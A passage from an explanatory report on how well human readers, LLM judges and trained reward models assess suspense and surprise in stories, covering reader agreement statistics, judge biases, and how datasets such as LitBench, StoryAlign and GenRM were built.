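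Comparing pairs of stories avoids a rating scale and matches the data that reward models train on. However, it doesn't measure the size of a difference, and a forced choice can make indifference look like a preference. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology undergraduates compared 60 pairs of stories of 400 to 600 words by recent language models. For each pair, they had to choose a winner on each of five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and an overall favourite. Two readers made the same choice 53.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.07.

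Earlier readers rated a mix of human stories and 2023-era machine stories on the same five qualities, with an alpha of about 0.72. Those stories differed much more in quality. The newer study also replaced ratings with forced choices, so closer pairs alone don't explain the drop in agreement. The drop is still a concern for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which depend on comparing drafts that may be just as close in quality.

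Allowing ties shows how many readers noticed no difference. In a second experiment, Xie and Riedl had 90 people compare 30 pairs of stories that differed only in whether they included small clues that the hero's plan would fail. The version with clues was judged more suspenseful in 57.9% of answers and the version without them in 10.9%, while 31.2% were ties. Dropping the ties would raise the share favoring the clues to 84%, and splitting them evenly would raise it to 73.5%. A report that gives only one of these three figures should say what happened to the ties.

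Xie and Riedl also varied whether the story explained the coming failure before or after it happened. 42.1% of readers found the first version more suspenseful and 36.3% the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. Brewer and Lichtenstein's theory would predict that explaining the failure beforehand is clearly more suspenseful. Agreement between readers in Xie and Riedl's studies was only fair, which makes a small effect hard to detect.

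Each reader provides the most information by ranking the stories. Someone who ranks the 16 drafts in Xia and colleagues' best-of-n test compares 120 pairs. But they have to keep 16 stories in mind, and the middle of a long ranking is probably less reliable than the ends. Short rankings, like the votes on four mystery endings, are a compromise.

### What a stated author changes

Readers' answers also depend on who they think wrote the text. Haverals and Martin (2025) tested this in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident in 99 styles. They chose 30 retellings, had GPT-4 write its own version of each, and asked judges which of the two better matched the named style. Some judges saw no author labels, some saw the correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped.

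| Judges | Chose GPT-4's version with no label | With the true label | When labelled as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. The models also changed their reasons. They praised the human version of a Cockney retelling for its phonetic spelling when the labels were true, but some called the same text caricatured or nearly incomprehensible when the labels were swapped.

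One retelling had to avoid the letter "e", but GPT-4's version contained nine of them. The models chose this version 29% of the time when it was correctly labelled and 64% of the time when it was labelled as written by a person. People chose it less often under the false label (18%) than under the true one (39%), although only about 30 people judged it in each condition. They seem to have kept to the rule about "e", which they could check. There is no such rule for suspense or surprise, so labels might affect judgements of them more, but Haverals and Martin asked only about style.

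Removing the label does not fully solve the problem, because readers can often guess whether a person or a machine wrote a story. When Ismayilzada and colleagues asked their judges to guess, the experts were right 94% of the time, the lay readers 81% and the language models 71%, compared with 50% by chance. The experts may therefore have disliked the machine stories partly because they believed a machine had written them. This matters less to a developer who compares drafts by a single model, because every draft has the same author.

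### Upvotes and readership counts

Websites where people post fiction are a cheaper source of judgements. Their users read by choice rather than for pay, and they cast far more votes than researchers could afford to collect in a study. Developers have built training datasets from these votes.

A story's vote total depends on both how many people read it and what share of them liked it. Suppose a story is posted an hour after its prompt, and 5% of its 2,000 readers upvote it. A better story is posted the next day, when only 200 people are still reading, and 20% of them upvote it. The first story gets 100 votes and the second gets 40, although readers were four times as likely to upvote the second. Sites that show popular posts first can widen this gap, because early votes bring more readers, who add more votes. Well-known authors also start with more readers.

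Readers who upvote a story aren't answering any particular question either. In the LitBench pair where the singer's microphone turns out to be a shampoo bottle, the votes can't show whether readers enjoyed the surprise or just the joke. Readership counts reflect readers' judgement of the story even less, because people decide to open a story before they have read it. The counts mostly reflect the title, the premise, the genre and where the site displayed the link. The share of readers who finish is a closer measure of suspense, but it favours short stories.

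*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* used upvotes only to shortlist writing prompts from Reddit. The researchers then filtered the list by hand and had readers judge the stories.

### How high a measure can score

Suppose two readers agree on 70% of pairs. Assume also that every pair has a consensus answer, that each reader picks it with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

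p² + (1 − p)² = 0.70

which gives p = (1 + √0.4)/2, or about 0.82. Each reader matches the consensus 82% of the time. A perfect judge, which always picks the consensus answer, would therefore score only 82% when the test labels come from single readers. If each label is instead the majority choice of three readers, the label is right 91% of the time and the perfect judge scores 91%.

These figures are upper limits, because real pairs are not equally hard. Suppose all readers agree on 40% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 60%. Two readers would again agree 70% of the time (40% plus half of 60%). But random choices can't be predicted, so the best possible judge would score 70%, however many readers contributed to each label. When two readers agree 70% of the time, the best possible score could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 82% against single readers' labels, and up to 91% against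 majorities of three. To find out where in that range it falls, researchers need several readers per pair, so they can see whether the disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated in a few pairs.

Sui and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other about as often as the readers in this example. The researchers treated that agreement rate as the highest score their model judge could reach. But they scored the judge against the majority vote of three annotators, and the highest possible score on that measure could be as high as 91%. The judge may therefore have had much more room to improve than they thought.

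Ratings have a similar limit. If two readers' ratings of the same stories correlate at 0.4, then about 40% of the variation in one reader's ratings is shared and the other 60% is personal or random. Averaging five readers leaves the shared part alone and cuts the rest to a fifth, or 12%. The reliability of the average is the shared part divided by the total, 0.40/0.52, or 0.77. In general, for k readers whose ratings correlate at r,

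reliability = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Even a measure that perfectly captured what readers' judgements have in common would correlate with their average judgement at no more than the square root of that average's reliability, which here is 0.88.

Readers can agree much less about surprise. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) cites figures from 2022 in which the average of three annotators' ratings had a reliability of 0.28 for surprise, the lowest of six criteria, compared with 0.46 for engagement. The formula for the reliability of an average implies that the ratings of two of those annotators would have correlated at only about 0.11.

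| Readers per story | Highest possible correlation if two readers correlate at 0.40 | Highest possible correlation if two readers correlate at 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

A correlation of 0.5 between a surprise measure and the average of three such annotators would be close to the maximum possible, but with the average of thirty it would be mediocre. Papers that report correlations therefore need to include the number of readers and how well they agreed.

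Readers' average ratings can make a good test even when individual readers agree little with each other. In *Reading a Suspenseful Literary Text Activates Brain Areas Related to Social Cognition*, 23 people rated the suspense of a story segment by segment, and the average correlation between pairs of readers was 0.31. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of all 23 readers' ratings has a reliability of 0.91, so a perfect measure could correlate with that average at 0.95.

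Researchers sometimes set the upper limit for a model's correlation with readers too low. Wilmot and Keller's "human upper bound" was the average correlation between two readers, 0.61 on the development stories and 0.71 on the test stories. Their best model's correlation with individual readers was 0.70 and 0.71. It could match or pass the bound because both readers' ratings are noisy, which lowers the correlation between them. By the square-root rule, a perfect measure could reach roughly 0.78 and 0.84.

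Wilmot and Keller also replaced workers who read implausibly fast, wrote poor summaries, or agreed too little with the other workers. The speed and summary checks catch carelessness, but the agreement check can also remove careful readers who felt something different, and it automatically raises the agreement figures.

### When disagreement is taste

All of this arithmetic assumes that readers share one answer and disagree only by mistake. Suppose instead that 60 of every 100 readers would always choose the niece's ending to the mystery of the missing will, and the other 40 would always choose the burglar's. Two readers picked at random would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), close to the 50% expected if they were guessing. The seven undergraduates agreed on their overall favourite 51.9% of the time, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether they were guessing or had different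 tastes.

The seven readers' individual records suggest that taste played a part. One preferred the story by the newer, reasoning-trained model in 80% of pairs, and another did so in only 36.7%. Someone choosing at random across all 60 pairs would almost never reach 80%. Some readers seemed to choose their favourites mainly by engagement and authenticity, while others gave weight to all five qualities. The researchers treat these patterns as exploratory because there were only seven readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers similarly hardly agreed on individual pairs, but as a group they still leaned clearly towards the prompted models' writing.

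*ARGUS* (2026) offers weaker evidence. Its annotators decided whether online comments counted as stories, with a kappa of 0.40. When the researchers split the annotators into two groups by how well they agreed with one another, kappa rose to 0.50 in one group and 0.61 in the other. They conclude that the disagreement reflects stable differences in perspective. But grouping people who agree raises agreement within each group even when the original differences were random. A better test would check whether agreement is still higher within the groups on new comments.

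The most direct test is to ask the same people again after a delay. Readers who were guessing would repeat their choice about half the time, while readers with firm tastes would nearly always repeat it. Adding more readers per story averages out the random error from guessing but doesn't resolve differences in taste. A thousand readers would give a very precise estimate of the 60–40 split between the two mystery endings, but a single score that put the niece first would still be wrong for 400 of them. A developer who wants to serve both groups needs a separate score for each, and enough readers in each group to estimate it.

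## Asking a language model to score a story

Few developers can pay several readers to judge every draft, especially when a writing model produces many thousands of them during training. A language model can score every draft on the same questions, but its suspense scores may not match the suspense readers feel.

### From a rubric to a score

A rubric lists the criteria a judge should use, usually with a definition and a scale for each. A program puts the story and the rubric into a prompt, collects the model's score for each criterion and averages the scores.

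EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, the public benchmark with 22 criteria, adds a round of comparisons. According to Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3*, each model under test writes three pieces for each of 32 prompts, 96 in all. The judge first marks each piece on its own, then compares pieces by different models. Glicko-2, a rating system also used in chess, turns the results of the comparisons into one rating per model, with larger wins counting for more. Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI* describes this rating as the leaderboard's main measure, because rubric marks separate the strongest models less clearly.

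Published descriptions differ on which model judges EQ-Bench. Codesota and Surge AI, which has a rival leaderboard, name Claude 3.7, while others name Claude Sonnet 4. The benchmark's software lets the user choose the judge. Two judges may give the same story different scores, so anyone quoting an EQ-Bench score should name the judge that produced it.

None of the 22 criteria is narrative tension, so suspense can raise a story's score only by raising its marks for something else. Adding suspense as a 23rd criterion would change the overall score little. If all criteria had equal weight and were marked out of 10, raising a story's suspense mark from 4 to 9 would raise its average by only 0.22 points, the same as one extra point on each of five other criteria. A developer who cares about suspense therefore needs to look at that mark separately.

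Separate marks are useful only if the judge considers each criterion separately. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) first asked their judge for 11 marks in one answer. The marks tended to rise and fall together, so the judge barely distinguished a fluent but derivative story from a rough but original one. The researchers then asked for each mark in a fresh prompt containing only that criterion and the story. This reduces the problem but takes 11 times as many requests.

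### Comparing two stories in both orders

EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* says comparing two texts is easier for judges than scoring them on many narrow criteria. A judge comparing two stories doesn't have to apply a numeric scale consistently, but it may favour one because of its position in the prompt.

The usual remedy, which Fein and colleagues used, is to run the comparison in both orders. If the judge picks the same story both times, that story wins. If it picks the same position both times, the comparison counts as a tie.

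Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of stories. In 60 of them it picks the same story in either order, and it agrees with readers on 45 of those. In the other 40 it always picks the story that comes first. If it judges each pair once, in a random order, it will agree with readers on about 65 pairs, because it will match them by chance on about half of the 40. If it judges each pair in both orders, the 40 count as ties, and it agrees with readers on 75% of the 60 pairs it decides.

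Splitting the ties evenly would bring the judge's accuracy back to 65%, so the judge itself hasn't improved. But a developer can now discard the 40 ties instead of training a writing model on about 20 wrong answers. Anyone who reports the 75% accuracy should also state that it leaves out 40% of the pairs. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, warn that researchers haven't explored the problems with such judges enough, although developers already use the judges' verdicts as training rewards.

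### Four suspense studies with models in place of readers

In *Do Language Models Agree with Humans Perceptions of Suspense in Stories?*, Matlin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated four psychological studies of suspense with language models. They gave the models nearly the same instructions as the original readers, had each model rate every text three times, and compared its average ratings with the readers' averages. The ten models they name date from 2023 and 2024 and are all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. They range from small models such as Llama 2 7B to the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

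The models read Gerrig and Bernardo's James Bond passages whole. The other three sets of texts were Brewer and Ohtsuka's short stories, the story from *Confronting a Paradox* about a boy waiting for a liver transplant, and E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman", which Lehne and Koelsch used in a 2015 study. The models read these one segment at a time and rated each segment before seeing the next, with the earlier segments and ratings still in the conversation.

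#### Whether a text is suspenseful

The easiest test was whether a model's rating fell on the same side of the scale's midpoint as the readers' average.

| Original study | Text | Models' average agreement with readers | Agreement from calling everything suspenseful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerrig and Bernardo | James Bond passages | 100% | 100% |
| Brewer and Ohtsuka | Short stories in 5 parts | 74% | Unknown |
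| *Confronting a Paradox* | Transplant story in 12 passages | 69% | About 68% |
| Lehne and Koelsch | "The Sandman" in 65 segments | 81% | About 83% |

Matlin and colleagues conclude that the models are quite competent at this yes-or-no judgement, but the last column makes that doubtful. Readers rated every Bond passage above the midpoint, so a judge could score 100% by calling every passage suspenseful, and all the models scored 100%. The column's figures for the transplant story and "The Sandman" are inferred from Llama 2 7B's results. Its accuracy (68% and 83%) and F1 scores (0.81 and 0.91) are both possible only if it called almost every segment suspenseful. F1 combines the share of "suspenseful" answers that were right with the share of suspenseful segments the model found, and gives no credit for correctly calling a segment unsuspenseful. On both texts, the average model did about as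 well as it would have by calling every segment suspenseful.

Results on the short stories varied widely, from 19% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen2 72B.

#### How much suspense, and when it turns

The models were worse at judging how much suspense there was. On the transplant story, their average squared error was 8.86, so they typically missed by about three points on a nine-point scale. Readers' average ratings rose by less than that over the whole story. The squared errors reported for the Bond passages can't be used. They average 13.18, but the paper's description implies that the models' and readers' ratings all lie between 4 and 7, in which case no squared error could exceed 9.

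The models did better at predicting whether suspense would rise or fall from one segment to the next. But they were much less reliable at turning points, where readers' suspense switched from rising to falling or the reverse. If suspense climbs through most of a story, a judge could get most steps right by always predicting a rise, but it would miss the peak. The peak is probably the most important part of the curve for a writer deciding where to put a revelation.

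The models also missed passages that are suspenseful only because of what came before. Matlin and colleagues suspected that the models were rating each paragraph in isolation, but adding "in relation to the storyline so far" to the prompt made no significant difference.

#### What happened when the text was damaged

Matlin and colleagues then altered the Bond passages and the transplant story in 11 ways. They shuffled sentences, swapped words, added typos, changed characters' names and encoded the text by shifting every letter three places in the alphabet. Another alteration removed sentences with negative or neutral wording, such as the one in the opening of the transplant story saying that the doctors weren't sure the boy would survive the wait.

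The researchers expected readers to feel less suspense because the altered texts would be harder to follow. For most alterations, the models' average rating changed by less than a point. For the transplant story, ratings even rose when the researchers changed names or inserted irrelevant sentences. They concluded that the models respond to cues within each segment and don't build an understanding of the story as readers do.

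This conclusion is plausible, but the test can't establish it, because no readers rated the altered texts. Readers would probably feel as much suspense if the boy were called Alex instead of Robert, so the rating should stay the same. One inserted distraction was "He looked for his hidden watch. He couldn't find it", which a reader might take for a clue. Shuffled sentences and coded text are better tests, but even in those, a change of just under a point wouldn't be negligible in a story where readers' averages moved by about two.

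### Scoring surprise and creativity

Tutone and colleagues compared an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, with 115 readers as judges of 200 stories, half by people and half by language models. The human stories came from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words in response to other prompts from the same forum. The model and the readers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria without being told who had written them.

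| Criterion | Readers' ratings of human and model stories | Judge's ratings of human and model stories | Kendall's τ between judge and readers, human stories only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 3.20 and 3.07 | 4.77 and 4.90 | 0.01 |
| Creativity | 3.16 and 3.27 | 4.90 and 5.00 | 0.23 |
| Elaboration (richness of detail) | 3.17 and 3.54 | 4.86 and 5.00 | 0.31 |

Readers saw little difference between the two groups of stories, rating the model stories significantly higher only on elaboration and authenticity. The judge rated the model stories significantly higher on all 11 criteria. It gave every model story 5 out of 5 on six criteria, including originality and creativity, so those scores don't distinguish one model story from another.

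On the human stories, the judge's marks for surprise had almost no correlation with readers' ratings (τ = 0.01, with a margin of error of roughly 0.13 either way). The readers' ratings may be part of the problem, because each story had only 2.2 on average. If these readers agreed as little about surprise as the annotators cited in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, the reader ceiling would be a τ of only about 0.3, but the judge's τ is well below even that.

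The judge's creativity scores also seem to measure something different from readers' scores. Readers' creativity ratings correlated with their ratings for novelty, originality, surprise and value, while the judge's correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration and showed no relation to its scores for surprise. Training a writing model on this judge's creativity score would therefore reward adding description more than improving a twist.

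The study has other weaknesses. About 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian read prose partly shaped by a language model, which could have hidden some of the difference between the two groups. Tutone and colleagues also point out that they tested only one judge, because they lacked computing resources, and that proprietary models such as GPT-5 might be biased to a different degree.

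### Unlikely words and unexpected events

A cheaper idea is to skip the rubric and measure how predictable the text is. Perplexity does this from the probability P that a language model gives to each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word), given the words before it. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(word | earlier words))

A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely next words.

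Perplexity is a poor measure of surprise in a story because it responds much more to style than to plot. It is computed from the average −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives each word, and one unexpected event barely affects an average over hundreds of words. Suppose a 500-word story has an average −ln P of 2, for a perplexity of 7.4. If the word that reveals the twist has a −ln P of 10 instead of 2, the perplexity rises only to 7.5. Slightly unusual wording throughout the story, enough to raise the average to 2.2, would increase it to 9.0.

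Perplexity is a poor substitute for readers' ratings. Tutone and colleagues found that it had weak negative correlations with almost all of them, which means readers slightly preferred more predictable prose. The strongest correlation was −0.23, with effectiveness. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared film plots by people with plots by language models, which they treated as less creative. The human plots had slightly lower perplexity (7.03 compared with 7.36), and the two groups overlapped heavily.

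Other text statistics did little better. The Creativity Index measures how much of a text doesn't appear verbatim in a large collection of web pages. In Tutone and colleagues' study, its correlation with readers' creativity ratings was 0.07. Stories whose sentences differed more in meaning tended to get slightly lower ratings, perhaps because they were less coherent. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive sentence structure and elaboration.

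Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) show why rare wording is a weak signal in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. They asked 26 professional writers to judge individual expressions in fiction by people and models. The writers were more likely to call an expression creative if its wording was rare, but only about 9% of their ratings for the rarest quarter of expressions were "creative". GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" didn't make sense in context. The expressions judged creative included the ordinary phrase "Even when you're here, you're not here", which one writer valued for what it revealed about the narrator's relationship.

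### Why judges and readers disagree

#### A preference for model-like prose

Judges may reward the kind of prose that language models write. In Tutone and colleagues' study, the judge gave higher marks on all 11 criteria, even novelty and surprise, to stories whose wording was more predictable to it. The model stories were more predictable and scored higher, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern, because it also appeared among the human stories alone. It did not appear among the model stories alone.

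Tutone and colleagues' judge preferred model-written text in general. They call this self-preference, but the judge was a Llama model and none of the stories came from Llama. A judge may also favour its own outputs. Wombatech quotes a statement from EQ-Bench that the benchmark doesn't control for this, which matters when a Claude judge ranks Claude models.

Other judges don't always prefer models' stories. Ismayilzada and colleagues' judges (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) rated models' five-sentence stories well above people's, but so did their lay readers. Lu and colleagues' judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the human film plots higher, with an average of 2.69 out of 5 compared with 2.02 for the model plots.

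If a judge raised the scores of all model-written stories equally, a developer's choice among drafts by one model would not be affected. But if the judge also favors the drafts that read most like model writing, training on its scores would make the writing more uniform.

#### Scores bunched at one end

A judge can't rank stories when it gives most of them the same mark. For surprise, Tutone and colleagues' judge took off only 23 points in total from 100 human stories and 10 from 100 model stories. The prompt probably contributed, because it defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality being scored. Any story with an obvious twist might therefore earn full marks for surprise, including the mystery in which an unknown burglar bursts in and confesses.

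Bunching can't be the whole explanation, however. The judge's marks for elaboration on the human stories were even closer to the maximum, averaging 4.86, but they still had some correlation with readers' ratings (τ = 0.31), while its marks for surprise had none.

Scores can also bunch at the bottom. Lu and colleagues counted a film plot as creative if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three of 300 plots passed, all of them human, so the test separated human plots from model plots with 51% accuracy, against 50% by chance. But the judge's average marks were clearly higher for human plots. If the marks were roughly normally distributed, a random human plot would outscore a random model plot about 76% of the time. The cut-off discarded most of the information in the marks. Even so, this is evidence only that the judge can separate human plots from model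 plots, not that it can rank the plots within either group.

#### Reading the whole story at once

A reader reaches a twist already expecting something else. A language model that judges the complete story has the twist in its prompt from the start, and nothing requires it to predict what a reader would have expected. It may therefore identify the twist without assessing whether it would surprise a reader.

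This could explain part of the result for surprise but not the errors in three of Matlin and colleagues' four suspense studies. The models in those three studies received only the story so far, yet they still missed passages that were suspenseful because of earlier events, and they had trouble with the turning points. Showing a story in order doesn't make a model predict what comes next, and the researchers asked the models only for ratings.

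### Stronger judges and better prompts

The judges that did worst on suspense and surprise were open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. Stronger judges can agree with people's overall preferences well above chance, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on LitBench and GPT-4o on StoryRMB. Neither result shows that the judges detect suspense or surprise, because the labels record only which story people preferred.

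Saakyan and colleagues gave a newer judge, GPT-5, a narrower task. They showed it some examples and asked it to pick out the expressions in a passage that professional writers would find novel. Its F1 score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 9.6 for random selection. It scored only 13.5 at finding expressions that didn't fit their context, compared with 2.3 for random selection.

They then found that the number of novel expressions GPT-5 identified per word predicted which of two passages expert writers preferred (p = 0.014). But every pair had one passage by a trained writer and one by a language model, so the count may mostly have distinguished human writing from model writing. A second test, which is closer to choosing among a model's drafts, used pairs in which models wrote both texts and members of the public chose between them. The relation was weaker there and just missed statistical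 significance (p = 0.054).

#### Faults that prompting repairs

Prompts can reduce some faults in how a judge uses its scale. Asking about one criterion at a time limits how much one score affects another. Asking the judge to compare two texts directly removes most ties, as Landesberg found with GPT-5 on chatbot answers. Repeating the comparison with the order swapped shows whether the judge's choice depends on position.

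A language model's judgement can change when the question is repeated or reworded. Lu and colleagues found that repeated judgements of the same text were consistent only 40% of the time over three runs. In a separate test on practical problem-solving, they asked whether each solution was "conventional" and then whether it was "unconventional", and the judge's answers contradicted each other for about 20% of solutions. Averaging several runs and wordings reduces this random variation, but it can't correct a preference that appears in every run, such as a preference for description over surprise.

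The same paper reports a correlation of 0.159 between a judge's scores and reviewers' scores for the contribution of research papers, so this result is not evidence about stories.

More elaborate prompting doesn't reliably make a judge agree more with readers. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested seven judges, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 200 short Persian literary texts that five people had rated. People wrote half the texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. Adding rated examples to the prompt generally lowered agreement with the human ratings. Neither a majority vote of three strong judges nor a debate between models consistently improved agreement. When the judges compared each text with a reference text, the results depended heavily on which reference the researchers chose.

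| Criterion | Average correlation with people's ratings, human texts | Average correlation with people's ratings, model texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Many of these texts were single sentences, so they had no plot in which suspense could build. But they can still be used to compare qualities that depend on wording with qualities that depend on a reader's response. Modarres and colleagues found that simple measures of vocabulary and novelty agreed with people on originality, fluency and elaboration about as well as the best judge did, at much lower cost. They proposed no such measure for emotion or attractiveness, where the judges agreed least with people.

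## Training a reward model on story preferences

A developer who has records of readers' choices can train a reward model on them instead of prompting a general model. The developer gathers preference pairs, removes shortcuts that would let a model predict the labels without judging the stories, trains a scalar or generative model, and tests it on pairs it hasn't seen. Three projects published in 2026 did this with very different labels.

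| | LitBench (Fein and colleagues) | StoryAlign (Xia and colleagues) | GenRM (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of training labels | Reddit upvotes | Readership counts, assumptions about which version is better, and language models' verdicts | Professional screenwriters and language models |
| Training pairs | 43,827 | About 100,000 | Over 4,000 from screenwriters, plus pairs labelled by models |
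| Test | 2,480 pairs | 1,133 sets of four stories | 500 pairs |
| Chance level | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Best untrained judge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 73% | GPT-4o, 66.3% | Claude Sonnet 4, 62.0% |
| Best trained model | 78% | 75.0% | 68.3% |

In each project, a trained model with 8 to 32 billion parameters beat the best general model that the researchers prompted as a judge. Those general models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may match the trained models.

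### Removing shortcuts from Reddit votes

Fein and colleagues built LitBench from the WritingPrompts forum and tried to keep differences in exposure from determining which story counted as preferred. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then paired stories only if the vote totals differed by at least 25% and the story with more votes was posted later. The preferred story therefore never had more time to collect votes, but the researchers acknowledge that a popular author or a good joke can still attract them.

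Length was another shortcut, since a program could have scored 65% on the remaining pairs just by picking the longer story. Fein and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in length and deleted some until preferred stories were shorter as often as they were longer.

The filters were tested by training small scalar models on larger, less filtered datasets. A model trained on 395,000 pairs that ignored posting times levelled off at 65% accuracy. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs that accounted for posting times but not length, levelled off at 70% and usually preferred the longer story. Both did worse than a model trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs. Part of that advantage arises because the test pairs had to pass the same filters. But the second model's preference for longer stories is a fault, and a writing model trained on its scores would probably learn to write longer stories.

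The researchers also split the stories by date, training on those from before 2023 and testing on those from 2023 or later. The later dates make it less likely that the language models used as judges had seen the test stories during their own training.

### Training a model to give reasons

On LitBench, the best scalar model, built on Llama 8B, and a generative model that answered only "A" or "B" both reached 78% accuracy. When Fein and colleagues trained the generative model to write out its reasoning first, imitating explanations by GPT-4.1, its accuracy fell to 72%.

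Li and colleagues found the opposite with GenRM. Their screenwriters had given a verdict on each pair without reasons, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the reasons. Gemini analysed each pair twice, with the stories in both orders, and the researchers kept an analysis only if both of Gemini's verdicts matched the screenwriter's. That left only about a third of the pairs (about 1,400 of roughly 4,000), when random guessing would have left a quarter.

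GenRM first learned to imitate these analyses. Li and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning on the screenwriters' pairs that had failed the filter and on new pairs where several language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed whichever story came first. GenRM wrote several analyses of each pair and received a reward of +1 for each verdict that matched the label and −1 for each that didn't. The training gave more weight to confident mistakes and uncertain correct answers, and less to confident correct ones.

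They compared models of three sizes on the 500 test pairs, where chance is 50%.

| Parameters | Scalar model | Generative model after imitation | Generative model after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 51.8% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| 14 billion | 53.2% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| 32 billion | 54.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |

None of the scalar models did clearly better than guessing on a test of this size. After imitation alone, the largest generative model was about as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4 (62.0%), and reinforcement learning added five points. Having GenRM write more analyses per pair during reinforcement learning helped, up to about eight. The analyses also shrank from over 3,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,500. The ablations don't separate the effect of the screenwriters' labels from that of the language models' labels, so it is unclear how much GenRM learned from the screenwriters.

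Differences in training and task could explain why reasoning helped GenRM but hurt LitBench's model. LitBench's model only learned to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations, while GenRM also learned which of its own analyses led to correct verdicts. GPT-4.1 scored only 70.2% on LitBench, so imitating it may have shifted the model's judgements towards GPT-4.1's. GenRM's stories also had to follow a given outline and set of characters, and a written analysis can check for a missing plot point. Such an analysis may be less useful for LitBench's task of predicting which story Reddit users will upvote.

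### Making 100,000 pairs

Xia and colleagues produced most of their training pairs automatically, using four methods.

| Method | Number of pairs | Preferred story | Rejected story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared premise | About 6,000 | The human story with more readers | The human story with fewer readers |
| Rewriting | About 30,000 | A human story | A language model's rewrite of it |
| Guided continuation | About 10,000 | A model's story, written with the human original in view | A model's story, written without it |
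| Model comparison | Roughly half the total | The story another language model preferred | The other story |

Each shared-premise pair consists of two stories from Douban, a Chinese website, that have the same genre or come from the same author's column. GPT-4o generated a premise to fit both. These are the only pairs that use data on readers' behaviour, and that data shows only which stories readers opened.

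The rewriting method works only if the human version is better. Some prompts had the model change only the ending. Since the two versions are otherwise identical, these pairs could in principle teach a reward model to prefer a prepared twist over an arbitrary one. In the mystery of the missing will, for example, the version with the niece's ending would be the preferred text, and a rewrite with the burglar would be the rejected one.

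Xia and colleagues describe the rewrites as deliberately flawed, but in several of their published prompts they ask for improvements, such as a more evocative and poetic version of plain narration, or more inner conflict. The rewrite is labeled the worse story even if it succeeds. The researchers checked 20 samples to test their assumption that the human version is better. Even if it was better in all 20, as many as one label in seven in the full dataset could still be wrong.

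The researchers first used the human continuation as the preferred text and a model's continuation as the rejected one. The resulting reward model scored below 30% on StoryRMB, where chance is 25%. They suspect it had learned superficial differences between human and machine prose. They then switched to guided continuations, so that models wrote both stories and the reward model would find it harder to rely on those differences.

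StoryReward-Qwen, the best model trained on these pairs, may still rely partly on the shortcut. It tends to pick stories that mix sentences of typical length with a few very short or very long ones, a pattern common in human writing. Kurtosis, which measures this pattern, was 12% higher in its picks than in the benchmark's preferred stories. Kurtosis was also higher when the model's picks were wrong, and Xia and colleagues suggest that the model may be using the pattern as a sign of quality.

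They tested three of the methods by replacing each method's pairs with pairs in which a larger model's story counted as better than a smaller model's. Accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.9% when they replaced the rewrites, to 72.8% when they replaced the guided continuations, and to 73.9% when they replaced the shared-premise pairs. The last drop is small enough to be chance on 1,133 test sets. The shared-premise group was also the smallest, but the result leaves little evidence that StoryReward's accuracy depends on data from readers.

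### When language models supply the answers

A reward model's accuracy measures agreement with readers only if readers supplied the test labels. If language models supplied them, the reward model can score well by reproducing those models' judgments, so it is circular to use the score as evidence that the reward model matches human preferences.

StoryRMB's labels came from three procedures:

- In 394 sets, models wrote all four stories. Four other models (GLM-4.5, Qwen2.5-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) scored them and largely agreed on the order. Annotators then checked the combined ranking, and it stood if they couldn't decide.
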